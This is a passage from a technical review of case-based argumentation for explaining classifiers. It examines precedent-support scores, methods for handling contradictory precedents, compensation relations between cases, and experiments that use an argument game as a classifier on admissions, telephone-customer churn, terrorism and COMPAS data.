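The other scores also eliminated most inconsistent forcings. The absolute score left 256 in the COMPAS data and 262 in the Supreme Court data, while the relative score left none in the COMPAS data and 52 in the Supreme Court data. But the relative score raised the average number of best precedents for a Supreme Court decision from 29 to 345, which makes the choice of precedent much more arbitrary. The number probably rose because the closest precedents are often the exceptional ones. Their relative scores are low, so they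 no longer exclude more distant precedents.

With the harmonic score, the number of best precedents rose in all six data sets, including by 29 per cent for the telephone customers and 53 per cent for the Supreme Court. Peters and colleagues consider this effect small, although in 2026 they described the criterion as a filter that reduces the number of best precedents.

### What a zero means

The COMPAS case base still contains the same 6,000 people with the same outcomes, so the zero doesn't mean that the data became consistent. The 2023 paper also reports that the number of removals needed for consistency fell from 1,268 to 0, but by the paper's own definition that number depends only on the case base, which the scores don't change. The researchers must have counted only the conflicts that remained after applying the scores.

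The definition was meant to stop the game from citing weakly supported precedents. As published, it can't do this, because a precedent that forces an outcome always remains a best precedent. The experiment must have used a stricter rule or a different way of counting, so its results don't show how the game would behave under the published definition.

Even if the game avoided contested precedents, users would lose the warning that a case conflicts with others, which Prakken and Ratsma found useful. Showing users the counts would preserve this warning. "Three of the four customers at least this likely to leave did leave" is a weaker but more honest defence than a precedent that seems to settle the matter.

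Deleting cases hides conflicts more thoroughly, because a deleted case can no longer serve as a precedent or a counterexample, or add to another precedent's support. The choice of what to delete can also be arbitrary. In the first example, removing either customer 3 or customer 4 would make the case base consistent, so a rule that only minimises deletions cannot choose between them. All four scores rank customer 3 above customer 4 without requiring either record to be deleted.

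### Contradictory precedents in law

Courts usually rank precedents by court and date instead of counting how many cases agree with them. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds an exception for decisions made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a binding precedent. Such a decision doesn't bind later courts, however many cases agree with it. Peters and colleagues suggest that future work add a ranking of courts to their scores.

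Sometimes no ranking settles the conflict. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops Horty's suggestion that a court may then make any decision that adds no new contradiction to those already in the case base. The model uses the courts' reasons as well as the outcomes of their decisions.

| Person | Facts for the home country | Facts for the person | Winner | Court's reason |
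|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | only one month abroad | permanent job abroad | home country | short stay |
| Mrs B | only one month abroad | permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs B | job |
| Mr C | only one month abroad, still owns a house at home | permanent job abroad | undecided | |

The first court held that a short stay outweighs a job, and the second held the reverse. To decide for Mr C, a court would have to hold that a job outweighs a short stay and a house at home together. Mrs B's case doesn't establish this, because she had no house at home, and Mr A's case implies the opposite. A decision for Mr C would add another contradiction, while a decision for his home country would not, so the court has to decide against him.

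Canavotto proves that at least one outcome is always permitted, so contradictory precedents never create contradictory obligations. If precedents support both outcomes, the court may choose either. Canavotto then suggests that one possible decision is better than another if it contradicts fewer precedents and has the support of at least as many.

Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, turn this reasoning into a debate in which each reply takes more of the facts into account. For Mr C, it can run as follows:

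- Proponent: He spent only one month abroad, so his home country wins.
- Opponent: He also had a permanent job there, and Mrs B won because of hers.
- Proponent: He also kept a house at home, so Mrs B's case no longer helps him, but Mr A's still supports the home country.

The user sees the contradictory precedent and learns why it doesn't decide the case.

### Letting precedents vote

Morello and Ciabattoni adapt Canavotto's ideas to the result model, which doesn't need the courts' reasons. Their *strict* rule predicts an outcome only if at least one precedent forces it and none forces the opposite. Their *majority* rule counts the precedents that force each outcome and abstains if there is a tie.

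They also propose a Bayesian rule that estimates how reliable each precedent is. If r other cases followed the precedent and s went against it, its reliability has a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution. A precedent that three out of four cases followed has an expected reliability of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. For one that 300 out of 400 followed, the figures are 0.75 and 0.02. The distribution therefore reflects the amount of evidence but, unlike the absolute score, doesn't treat a large number of agreeing cases as authority in itself. Each precedent then counts as a vote for its outcome with a probability equal to its reliability.

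Many weak precedents can still outvote a strong one. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray replace the vote with LOPA (log-odds precedent aggregator), in which a precedent with reliability θ multiplies the odds of its own outcome by θ/(1 − θ). Suppose both outcomes are equally common, three precedents for the plaintiff are each right half the time, and one for the defendant is right nine times out of ten. In a vote, the plaintiff can expect 1.5 votes and the defendant 0.9. In LOPA, the plaintiff's precedents each multiply the odds by 1, which has no effect, and the defendant's multiplies them by 9, so the defendant has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

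LOPA also discards redundant precedents. In one roadside case, the driver was nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious answers, and there was a fourth factor labelled "other". Two precedents forced a finding of suspicion, one with the first three factors and one with only nervousness and suspicious answers. In a third precedent, which had all four factors, the court had found too little suspicion. The majority rule predicted suspicion by two to one. LOPA dropped the two-factor precedent, gave the four-factor precedent more weight than the three-factor precedent, and correctly predicted that the court would find too little suspicion.

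The researchers tested the methods on 201 decisions, which they split randomly into training and test cases 30 times. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1-scores for the two outcomes. The last column counts each abstention as a prediction of "suspicion", the more common outcome.

| Method | Cases decided | Macro-F1, cases decided | Macro-F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
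| Majority rule | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian vote | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Weighting precedents by reliability predicted outcomes hardly any better than counting them. Each test set had only about 40 decisions, so the difference of 0.003 between LOPA and the majority rule is negligible. Morello and colleagues expect weighting to help more on other data, because the courts in this set decided many borderline cases in favour of suspicion, which improves the results of methods that also tend to find suspicion.

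LOPA gives shorter explanations, averaging 2.5 precedents per decision compared with 6.1 for the Bayesian vote, and a confidence level for each prediction. When the researchers made LOPA abstain about as often as the strict rule, it abstained on many cases whose precedents all supported the same outcome and made high-confidence predictions for some with precedents on both sides. Conflicting precedents are therefore only a rough sign that a prediction is unreliable, and a single unopposed precedent can be weak evidence if other cases have often contradicted it.

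## What entitles the proponent to say that a difference does not matter

Weighting precedents by their support affects which case the proponent cites. If the focus case is weaker than the cited precedent in some respect, the proponent still has to explain why the weakness doesn't matter.

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* leaves it to an unspecified set, *sc*, to determine what compensates for what. The opponent has no reply to a compensation claim, so the exchange ends there. Whether a user should believe the claim depends on what someone puts into *sc*.

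### Reasons from a hierarchy or from values

One option is a factor hierarchy like CATO's. Under Prakken and colleagues' definitions, two factors with a common ancestor in the hierarchy can substitute for each other if they favour the same side, and can cancel each other if they favour opposite sides. Bribery replaced deception on this kind of basis in the game for F1.

The definition is very permissive because the common ancestor can be any number of levels up. In CATO's full hierarchy, the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy and the value of the information both bear on whether it is a trade secret. Security measures could therefore substitute for evidence of value, even though a well-guarded secret may be worthless. This problem doesn't arise in the Mason example because its simplified hierarchy has only one level of abstract factors.

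A hierarchy is less helpful when two factors concern quite different matters, as when the plaintiff in F1 claims that the bribe outweighs the reverse-engineerable product. For such claims, Prakken and Ratsma sketch argument schemes, which are patterns of reasoning with explicit premises. The claim about the bribe would look like this:

- The reverse-engineerable product favours the defendant in F1 and was absent from c1.
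- The bribe favours the plaintiff in F1 and was absent from c1.
- The bribe outweighs the reverse-engineerable product.
- Therefore, the bribe cancels the reverse-engineerable product.

The third premise needs its own argument, based on the values that the factors serve:

- Deciding for the defendant because the product is reverse-engineerable promotes economic competition.
- Deciding for the plaintiff because of the bribe promotes honesty.
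- Honesty matters more than economic competition.
- Therefore, the bribe outweighs the reverse-engineerable product.

The opponent now has an argument to attack. In ASPIC+, the formal framework that Prakken and colleagues use, the opponent can deny a premise, argue for the opposite conclusion, or point to an exception that makes the inference inapplicable.

For example, the opponent could use c2 to challenge the ranking of honesty above competition. The defendant in c2 had also bribed an employee, but he won. Two factors favoured him, namely that the information was obtainable elsewhere and that the plaintiff had disclosed it. If the first factor serves competition, the court ranked competition, together with whatever value the disclosure serves, above honesty.

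The proponent has a better argument from c1. Suppose that deception and bribery both bear on honesty, and that "obtainable elsewhere" and "reverse-engineerable" both bear on competition. The two cases also share the security measures and the disclosure. The same values were therefore at stake on each side in both cases, and the plaintiff won c1. The proponent is using a precedent as evidence for a ranking of values, as Bench-Capon and Sartor propose. On their account of the wild animal cases, Keeble shows that productivity and property rights together outweigh the avoidance of lawsuits. They add that anyone who still rejects the ranking has moved from arguing about the law to arguing about politics and general morality.

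Explicit premises also give Mason more possible replies. His argument failed because he could not answer the point that the products in Bryce were identical (F18). Prakken and colleagues suggest that he could dispute the factors themselves. He could argue that the distillery's drink was so obviously identical to his that nobody recorded the fact, or that F18 is too weak to distinguish the cases.

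### Conditions on compensation

Van Woerkom and colleagues don't propose a particular source of compensations. They ask what conditions a relation between strengths and weaknesses should meet to count as compensation, and they suggest three:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotone | If some strengths compensate for a weakness, those strengths together with any others do so too. |
| Antitone | If some strengths compensate for several weaknesses, they also compensate for any selection of those weaknesses. |
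| Linear | If one set of strengths compensates for one set of weaknesses, and a second set of strengths for a second set of weaknesses, all the strengths together compensate for all the weaknesses. |

The example is again about the risk of reoffending. A 45-year-old man with four prior offences received a high-risk rating, and the new case is a 50-year-old man with five. The second man is a weaker example of high risk because he is older, but a stronger one because he has more offences. An assessor might hold that once someone has at least four prior offences, nothing else matters. On that view, the second man's five offences compensate for his age. This rule meets all three conditions.

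The first two conditions apply a fortiori reasoning to compensation. Linearity comes from the factor version of the game, in which the proponent can answer part of an objection by substitution and the rest by cancellation. It is harder to accept because it allows the same strengths to be counted twice. If a monthly charge that is $7 lower could make up for either three fewer months of membership or $21 less in total costs, linearity would require it to make up for both at once.

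Another problem is that the compensation relation depends only on the new case's values. Suppose the assessor has no rule about four offences but thinks a difference of five years is too small to matter. To express this, the assessor would have to specify that having five offences and being male compensates for being 50. The proponent could then also cite a 20-year-old as a precedent, despite the 30-year difference. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore replace the relation with one between complete cases, which can also depend on the precedent's age.

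### The game without a dialogue

This relation between cases makes the game itself unnecessary. A precedent *p* *justifies* the outcome of a focus case *f*, written p ⊑ f, if

- *p* forces the outcome of *f*, or
- the strengths of *f* relative to *p* compensate for its weaknesses.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a proponent who opens with *p* has a winning strategy if and only if p ⊑ f. The proof resembles Prakken and Ratsma's, except that *sc* may now rule out a compensation. If *p* forces the outcome, the proponent wins trivially, as before. Otherwise, the opponent can play Worse, and the proponent loses unless *sc* allows a compensation. An allowed compensation also supplies the transformed precedent that answers every counterexample.

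Counterexamples therefore never affect who wins. An explanation is a best precedent that justifies the outcome, and a program can find it without constructing any arguments or attacks.

The proof assumes that the proponent relies on all the strengths of the focus case, but the game also lets the proponent rely on only some of them. This makes no difference if compensation is monotone. Otherwise, some of the strengths might succeed where the full set fails, and the proponent could win the game even though the relation doesn't hold.

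The dialogue thus adds nothing to the verdict, but it may make the verdict easier to follow, because it puts each objection next to its answer and shows the user precedents with the opposite outcome. A table of strengths and weaknesses with a list of counterexamples would contain the same information, and neither paper tests which format people understand better. If the players could argue about the compensation, the dialogue would do more than present the result.

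### Preferences with exceptions

In 2025, Peters and colleagues made this possible by treating *sc* as an argumentation framework of its own. The proponent may use a compensation only if it belongs to the grounded extension of this second framework. An argument for a compensation has three premises: the focus case is worse than the precedent on some dimensions, it is better on others, and the dimensions on which it is better outweigh those on which it is worse. The first two premises follow from the recorded facts, so only the third, which Peters and colleagues call a *preference*, can be disputed.

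Suppose a classifier labels an incident with ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon as terrorism. The proponent cites a terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon. As before, casualties point towards terrorism and sophistication points away from it. An expert could supply the following arguments:

- Casualties outweigh sophistication if there are at least four of them.
- This doesn't hold if the weapon is extremely sophisticated.
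- That exception doesn't apply if there are at least 30 casualties.

The ten casualties compensate for a sophisticated weapon because neither exception applies. If the weapon were extremely sophisticated, the first exception would defeat the preference, and the proponent could not use the compensation. If there were also 35 casualties, the second exception would defeat the first and restore the preference. The paper's diagram of this example prints the two sides of the preference in reverse.

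The conditions can also combine several features. In another example, casualties and public fear together outweigh sophistication if

0.3 × casualties + 0.7 × fear ≥ 10.

An attack with five casualties and a fear score of 13 meets this condition, since 1.5 + 9.1 = 10.6. Other conditions could concern time and place, because an organisation's attacks may follow a pattern only in certain years and regions. An expert could even justify an empty reply by arguing that in Belfast in 1969 the number of casualties and the type of weapon didn't matter. These examples illustrate the format and are not findings about terrorism.

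Peters and colleagues also allow two preferences to point in opposite directions, so that casualties and sophistication can each compensate for the other. They suggest this may indicate that two features represent the same underlying concept, as a security alert and the number of security measures might both represent preparedness. Allowing both preferences also makes compensation easier for both sides, so with suitable precedents a proponent could defend either outcome for the same incident.

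### Learning preferences from the classifier

Experts may not have their knowledge in this form, so Peters and colleagues also derive preferences from data. They combine two existing tools.

The RIPPER algorithm learns if–then rules. It searches for a rule that covers many cases with the target outcome and few without it, and prunes the rule to avoid fitting accidental details. It then sets aside the cases the rule covers and repeats the process on the rest. The rules provide conditions under which a preference might hold, but they don't rank the features.

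SHAP provides the ranking. It measures how much each feature contributes to a classifier's output, averaged over all the combinations of other features that might already be known. For example, a classifier might use only two features, the monthly charge and the length of membership. If learning the monthly charge raises the predicted chance of leaving by 20 percentage points when nothing else is known, and by 10 when the length of membership is known, the monthly charge has a SHAP score of 15 points. Peters and colleagues calculate these scores from the black-box classifier whose predictions need defending.

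For each rule *k* that RIPPER finds, let CBₖ be the cases that meet its conditions, and let φ_d(c) be the square of the SHAP score of feature *d* in case *c*. The importance of a set of features D is

Iₖ(D) = (1 / |CBₖ|) × Σ φ_d(c), summed over every d in D and every c in CBₖ.

Under the conditions of rule *k*, a set of features B outweighs another set W if they have no features in common and

(Iₖ(B) − Iₖ(W)) / Iₖ(W) > δ.

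The threshold δ determines how much more important B must be than W. With δ = 2, B must be more than three times as important.

Suppose that RIPPER finds the rule "if the membership is shorter than 12 months, the customer leaves", and that two customers in the case base meet its condition. These made-up SHAP scores are in percentage points:

| | Length of membership | Monthly charge | Payment method |
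|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Customer 2 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Average of the squares | 125 | 250 | 25 |

Three features allow six comparisons between sets with no features in common:

| More important set | Less important set | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| membership and charge | payment | (375 − 25) / 25 = 14 |
| charge | payment | (250 − 25) / 25 = 9 |
| membership | payment | (125 − 25) / 25 = 4 |
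| charge and payment | membership | (275 − 125) / 125 = 1.2 |
| charge | membership | (250 − 125) / 125 = 1 |
| charge | membership and payment | (250 − 150) / 150 = 0.67 |

With δ = 2, only the first three preferences hold. Suppose the classifier predicts that a new customer of ten months will leave, and the proponent cites an earlier customer who left. If the new customer has a higher monthly charge but a payment method less typical of people who leave, the charge compensates for the payment method. If the new customer has instead been a member for longer than the earlier one, the higher charge doesn't compensate. With δ = 0.5 it would, because all six preferences would hold.

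The table also shows why linearity is a doubtful requirement. With δ = 0.8, the monthly charge outweighs either membership or payment method alone, but not both together, which is how weighing normally works.

A more serious limitation is that the formula ignores how much the two cases differ, so a charge that is $1 higher compensates for the payment method just as well as one that is $50 higher. SHAP measures how strongly a feature influences predictions for a group of customers, but the proponent needs to know whether one particular difference makes up for another. An expert could deal with this by setting a minimum difference, but RIPPER's rules contain only simple conditions on single features.

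Adding up the scores also counts overlapping features twice. Peters and colleagues therefore block a preference if the correlation between any two strengths exceeds a second threshold, ε. Their formula applies this test only to strengths, so overlapping weaknesses, such as the telephone customer's shorter membership and lower total costs, still count twice.

### The test on terrorist attacks

Peters and colleagues tried the method on the Global Terrorism Database, using incidents after 1997. A classifier that combines many decision trees predicted whether an incident was a suicide attack, which matters to authorities judging whether a second attack is likely. The classifier used numerical features and the type of attack, since these are likely to be known soon after an incident. It was correct 98 per cent of the time and had an F1-score of 0.80.

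RIPPER produced 56 rules that appeared in more than one of five training runs. One of them predicts a suicide attack if the incident was a bombing in 2013 or 2014 with fewer than two perpetrators. Under this rule, the number of terrorists killed and the year had a combined importance of 5.85, compared with 0.34 for the number of people wounded and the ransom paid. The relative difference is about 16, so the preference holds even with δ = 5, the highest value in the experiment.

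This preference is not a very informative reason. Suicide attackers normally die in the attack, so the number of terrorists killed is almost part of the outcome. The rule already restricts the year to 2013 or 2014, and it is hard to see why a bombing in 2014 should need fewer wounded than one in 2013 to count as a suicide attack.

The number of preferences is also a problem. Peters and colleagues report a maximum of 115,192 different preferences. They say they limited the search to the eight most important features and to sets of at most three, but 56 rules could then yield only about 85,000 preferences, so the experiment must have considered more features. Raising δ reduced the number of preferences, but the sets stayed large. They averaged more than 2.5 features, so most contained three, although the paper describes two as the most common size.

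Peters and colleagues think experts can realistically inspect every rule and the strongest preferences, but not every preference. The experiment counted the preferences and measured their size. It didn't test whether experts agreed with them or how often the preferences supplied the compensation a proponent needed.

In 2026, Peters and colleagues introduced a simpler version without RIPPER. It sums the absolute SHAP scores over the whole case base and uses δ = 2. The two thresholds are not equivalent, because the original version squares the scores, which exaggerates differences. If one feature always has twice the SHAP score of another, its importance is four times as high in the original version, enough to pass the threshold of 2, but only twice as high in the simpler one. The researchers used both versions to make predictions, which on some data sets were about as accurate as a decision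 tree's.

### Expert judgement or the classifier's own weights

An expert who claims that casualties outweigh sophistication is making a claim about terrorism, which another expert can challenge with evidence. A justification needs this kind of support, but providing it takes a lot of work. Even eight features in sets of at most three allow 1,526 comparisons before anyone adds a condition or an exception. Trade secrets lawyers have already done much of this work, but a telephone company would have to do all of it.

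Learned preferences are easy to obtain, but they are claims about the classifier. One reason Peters and colleagues calculated the SHAP scores from the black box was to keep the justification close to that model. This partly addresses a warning by van Woerkom and colleagues that a justification which doesn't reflect the real reasons for a decision may be a rationalisation.

The closer link makes the defence circular, though. Suppose the classifier gives far too much weight to a customer's sex. Sex will then get a very high SHAP score, and the proponent may claim that being a man makes up for a short membership. The proponent is then using the classifier's mistake to defend the prediction to a user who doubted it. In their 2026 paper, Peters and colleagues acknowledge that a black-box component remains when a program discovers the preferences.

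Their solution is to let experts debate and modify what the program finds. It may be more practical to have an expert check only the preference that a particular justification uses. The man's defence in the telephone example uses just one preference, and someone who knows the business could judge whether it is plausible. If the expert rejected it, the proponent would lose that reason but might still win. Peters and colleagues propose adding preferences that hold unconditionally and have an empty set of strengths, so that the proponent can always fall back on an empty reply and every prediction is still guaranteed a defence.

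## The game used as the classifier

If the proponent can give an empty reply, every prediction has a defence, so winning the game can't show which prediction is right. Without empty replies, only some outcomes have a defence, and the game itself could serve as the classifier. Peters and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper with a program that plays the game twice for each new case, once for each outcome. The proponent may claim compensation only if a learned preference supports the claim.

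### One incident, two games

In one example, officials want to know whether an incident with three casualties and a simple weapon was terrorism. The case base contains a terrorist attack with 15 casualties and a highly sophisticated weapon. As before, casualties point towards terrorism and sophistication points away from it.

In the game for "terrorism", the proponent cites this attack as a precedent, and the opponent objects that the new incident had fewer casualties. The proponent can reply that the simpler weapon makes up for this, but only if the program has learned that weapon sophistication outweighs casualties.

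The game for "not terrorism" needs a precedent with that outcome. Suppose there is just one, which also involved a simple weapon. The result then depends on its casualties and on the learned preference:

| Casualties in the non-terrorist precedent | Does the weapon outweigh casualties? | Can the proponent defend "terrorism"? | Can the proponent defend "not terrorism"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
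| 2 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

If the precedent had two casualties, the new incident is a weaker example of "not terrorism" and has no strengths that compensate for this. If the precedent had four, it forces the outcome "not terrorism" for the new incident.

A case has a *single justification* if the proponent can defend only one outcome, and a *double justification* if the proponent can defend both. If only one outcome can be defended, the program predicts it. If the proponent can defend both or neither, the program predicts the majority class, which is the more common outcome in the data. Peters and colleagues mention other possible defaults, such as the presumption of innocence or the outcome that would do less harm if wrong.

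The third row of the table shows a weakness of this design. The program treats the two outcomes as tied, even though a precedent forces "not terrorism" and "terrorism" depends on a compensation. Counterexamples never affect who wins, so the program doesn't compare the two defences. Peters and colleagues suggest that a later version could count the winning strategies on each side or penalise contradictory precedents.

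### Accuracy and the majority class

The experiments used four data sets: 500 university applicants, 7,000 telephone customers, 7,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database and 7,000 people from the COMPAS data. The outcome for each incident was whether it was a suicide attack, and the outcome for each person in the COMPAS data was whether they reoffended.

The researchers set aside a fifth of each data set as a *holdout set*. They used the rest for five-fold cross-validation, as Prakken and Ratsma had done with their classifiers. They compared the game with a decision tree and a random forest, both with the default settings of a standard software library. They tested two versions of the game, one for each way of learning preferences described earlier. The conditional version uses RIPPER's rules, and the global version does not.

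The table gives the average *accuracy* (the percentage of correct predictions) in cross-validation. The first row shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

| | Admissions | Telephone customers | Suicide attacks | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority class | 92.2 | 73.4 | 94.8 | 65.6 |
| Decision tree | 89 | 73 | 98 | 64 |
| Random forest | 92 | 79 | 98 | 66 |
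| Game, conditional | 92 | 77 | 95 | 67 |
| Game, global | 93 | 76 | 95 | 66 |

The game seems to perform about as well as the other methods on three of the four data sets. But on admissions and reoffending, no method beats the first row by more than about one percentage point, and the decision tree does worse than that row. On suicide attacks, the game does only as well as a program that never predicts an attack.

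The global version's results on the 1,400 incidents in the holdout set show how little accuracy means here. The paper doesn't list the counts, but the following ones reproduce its published scores:

| | Actual suicide attacks | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Game predicted a suicide attack | 4 | 2 |
| Game predicted no suicide attack | 68 | 1,326 |

The game classified 1,330 of the 1,400 incidents correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent, but it missed 68 of the 72 suicide attacks. This weakness shows up in two other measures.

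The *macro F1-score* starts from precision and recall. Of the six incidents that the game called suicide attacks, four were, so its precision was 0.67. It found four of the 72 suicide attacks, so its recall was 0.06. The F1-score for an outcome is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 0.10 for suicide attacks and 0.97 for other incidents. The macro F1-score is the plain average of the two, 0.54, so the rare outcome counts as much as the common one.

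The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes. If TP and TN are the correct predictions of each outcome, and FP and FN the wrong ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 if every prediction is correct and around 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. In this example it is 0.18.

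These are the cross-validation results, with the macro F1-score first and the MCC second:

| | Admissions | Telephone customers | Suicide attacks | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority class | 0.48 / 0 | 0.42 / 0 | 0.49 / 0 | 0.40 / 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.64 / 0.28 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.18 |
| Random forest | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.22 |
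| Game, conditional | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.67 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.15 |
| Game, global | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.07 |

The game's best result, on admissions, did not recur on the holdout set, where the decision tree had an MCC of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the conditional version and 0.46 for the global version. That set contains only about eight refused applicants, so one or two of them can change the ranking. The conditional version's score for suicide attacks also fell, from 0.38 to 0.11. Its small lead over the decision tree on telephone customers is more reliable, because it appears in both tests (0.36 against 0.31, and 0.33 against 0.28).

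### Cases with only one defence

Many of these predictions came from the majority-class default. The next table gives the percentage of cases for which the proponent could defend one outcome, both or neither.

| | Conditional: one / both / neither | Global: one / both / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 86 / 12 / 2 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| Telephone customers | 71 / 16 / 13 | 19 / 81 / 0 |
| Suicide attacks | 76 / 12 / 12 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
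| Reoffending | 14 / 86 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |

The global version used the default for 97 per cent of its decisions on reoffending, so its accuracy of 66 per cent is essentially the share of people who did not reoffend. It probably used the default so often mainly because the precedents contradicted each other, since hardly any of the COMPAS cases were consistent under the a fortiori rule.

Double justifications among the telephone customers have a different explanation. Whether a precedent forces an outcome doesn't depend on the preferences, so precedents can force both outcomes for at most the 16 per cent of customers who have a double justification in the conditional version. In the global version 81 per cent have one, and most of these must come from compensation. A few features with high importance scores can probably compensate for almost any weakness, whichever outcome the proponent is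 defending.

Peters and colleagues then recalculated all the scores using only the cases with a single justification. The table gives the MCC in cross-validation and the approximate number of cases in each test.

| Data and version | Cases per test | Game | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, conditional | 69 of 80 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Admissions, global | 60 of 80 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
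| Telephone customers, conditional | 795 of 1,120 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Telephone customers, global | 213 of 1,120 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Suicide attacks, conditional | 851 of 1,120 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Suicide attacks, global | 840 of 1,120 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reoffending, conditional | 157 of 1,120 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Reoffending, global | 34 of 1,120 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

On these cases, the game did better than both other methods on every data set except the one on suicide attacks. Its accuracy on the reoffending data rose to about 75 per cent.

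The selection favours the game, though, because it removes exactly the cases that the game could not decide, and the random forest is then tested on the cases that remain. A random forest also produces a degree of confidence, so a fairer test would let it abstain on the same number of cases, those where its confidence is lowest. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

The random forest's MCC also rose, from 0.44 to 0.81, on the 19 per cent of telephone customers with a single justification in the global version. These customers are therefore easier to classify by any method. A single justification may be more useful for identifying easy cases than for classifying them.

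A double justification can be a warning in the same way. The global version found a single justification for 1,008 incidents in the holdout set, and only four of these were suicide attacks. Of the 392 incidents with a double justification, 68 (about one in six) were suicide attacks, but the default labelled them all as not suicide attacks. The opposite default would have caught all 72 suicide attacks but raised 326 false alarms. That might be the better choice for authorities worried about a second attack.

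Peters and colleagues propose letting the game decide the cases with a single justification and a stronger classifier decide the rest. The game could then return to its original role and defend the stronger classifier's predictions, with empty replies allowed again. Users would need to know whether a defence was for the game's own decision or for the stronger classifier's prediction, because only the first kind could have failed.

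### One tree per case, or one for all

The main reason to accept lower accuracy would be that people can follow the game more easily. Peters and colleagues did not test this on users, but they compared the size of the winning strategies with that of the decision trees. *Depth* is the number of steps from the root to a *leaf*, the end of a branch. The game's figures are for the conditional version on the holdout sets.

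| | Decision tree: average depth | Decision tree: leaves | Game: average depth | Game: average leaves | Game: most leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4.9 | 38 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Telephone customers | 11.1 | 1,091 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 121 |
| Suicide attacks | 6.6 | 118 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 56 |
| Reoffending | 14.6 | 1,993 | 2.7 | 71.9 | 1,093 |

The game's trees are always shallow because each branch ends after either one move, which is a lone citation, or three. An average depth of 1.22 for admissions therefore means that only about 11 per cent of the strategies contained any argument. In the rest, the user saw only one precedent. For reoffending, about 86 per cent of the strategies contained an argument.

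The number of leaves depends mostly on the number of counterexamples. The opponent can distinguish the cited precedent only once, so a strategy with 1,093 leaves must include at least 1,092 counterexamples. The counterexamples all get the same reply, so a program could show them as a single line with a count.

Comparing the leaves directly is unfair because the decision tree covers every possible case, while a winning strategy covers only one. Someone who asks about one prediction only has to follow one path through the tree, about 11 simple tests for a telephone customer. In the game, the same person usually sees a single precedent but has to compare it with the new customer on some 20 features, so neither explanation is clearly shorter.

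A reader can understand the whole classifier by reading the decision tree, if it is small enough. With the game as the classifier, they would have to read the entire case base, with its thousands of precedents, plus the tendencies and the preferences.

The decision trees were also larger than necessary. With the default settings, the software keeps splitting the cases until it can no longer separate different outcomes. The tree for reoffending has 1,993 leaves for 5,600 training cases, an average of fewer than three people per leaf. Peters and colleagues consider five or six levels about the most that people can interpret. A tree limited to that depth would have been a better comparison and might well have predicted more accurately.

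### Fitness to drive

Instead of using compensation, a classifier can decide cases that the precedents don't force by copying the outcome of the most similar precedent. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, compared this approach with the a fortiori rule on 30,584 decisions by experts at the Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification about whether people were medically fit to drive. Of these decisions, 15,843 form the inconsistent administrative case base mentioned earlier. The other 14,741 contain free text, which has no natural order, so the a fortiori rule doesn't apply to them.

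The similarity measure adds up the differences between two cases across all features, ignoring tendencies. Each difference is between 0 and 1. Equal values differ by 0, and a health problem recorded in only one of the cases counts as 1. For numbers x and y, the difference is |x − y| / |x + y|, so eyesight scores of 0.5 and 1.0 differ by 0.33.

The researchers tested four methods on 7,630 cases, of which 3,730 had the outcome "fit". Precision and recall are for that outcome.

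| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar precedent | 91.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise most similar precedent | 91.2% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "fit" | 69.6% | 62.2% | 96.5% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "unfit" | 63.9% | 95.2% | 27.6% |

The paper's abstract describes the combined method as the most accurate, but in the paper's results the similarity measure alone was slightly more accurate. The master's thesis behind the study, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, also reports that the combination did not outperform similarity.

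The results in the last two rows of the table depend more on the defaults than on precedent, because the precedents forced a single outcome in only 2,926 of the test cases. From the published counts, we can calculate that the a fortiori rule was right in 2,742 of these, or 93.7 per cent. The combined method and the pure similarity method treat all the other cases alike, so their totals differ only because of these 2,926. Similarity must therefore have been right in about 2,785 of them, or 95.2 per cent, which is slightly better than the a fortiori rule even where that rule gave a clear answer.

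Nouwens and colleagues blame the inconsistent case base for many of the errors. In some other cases, the office's experts found that a feature had the wrong tendency, even though an expert had checked the tendencies beforehand.

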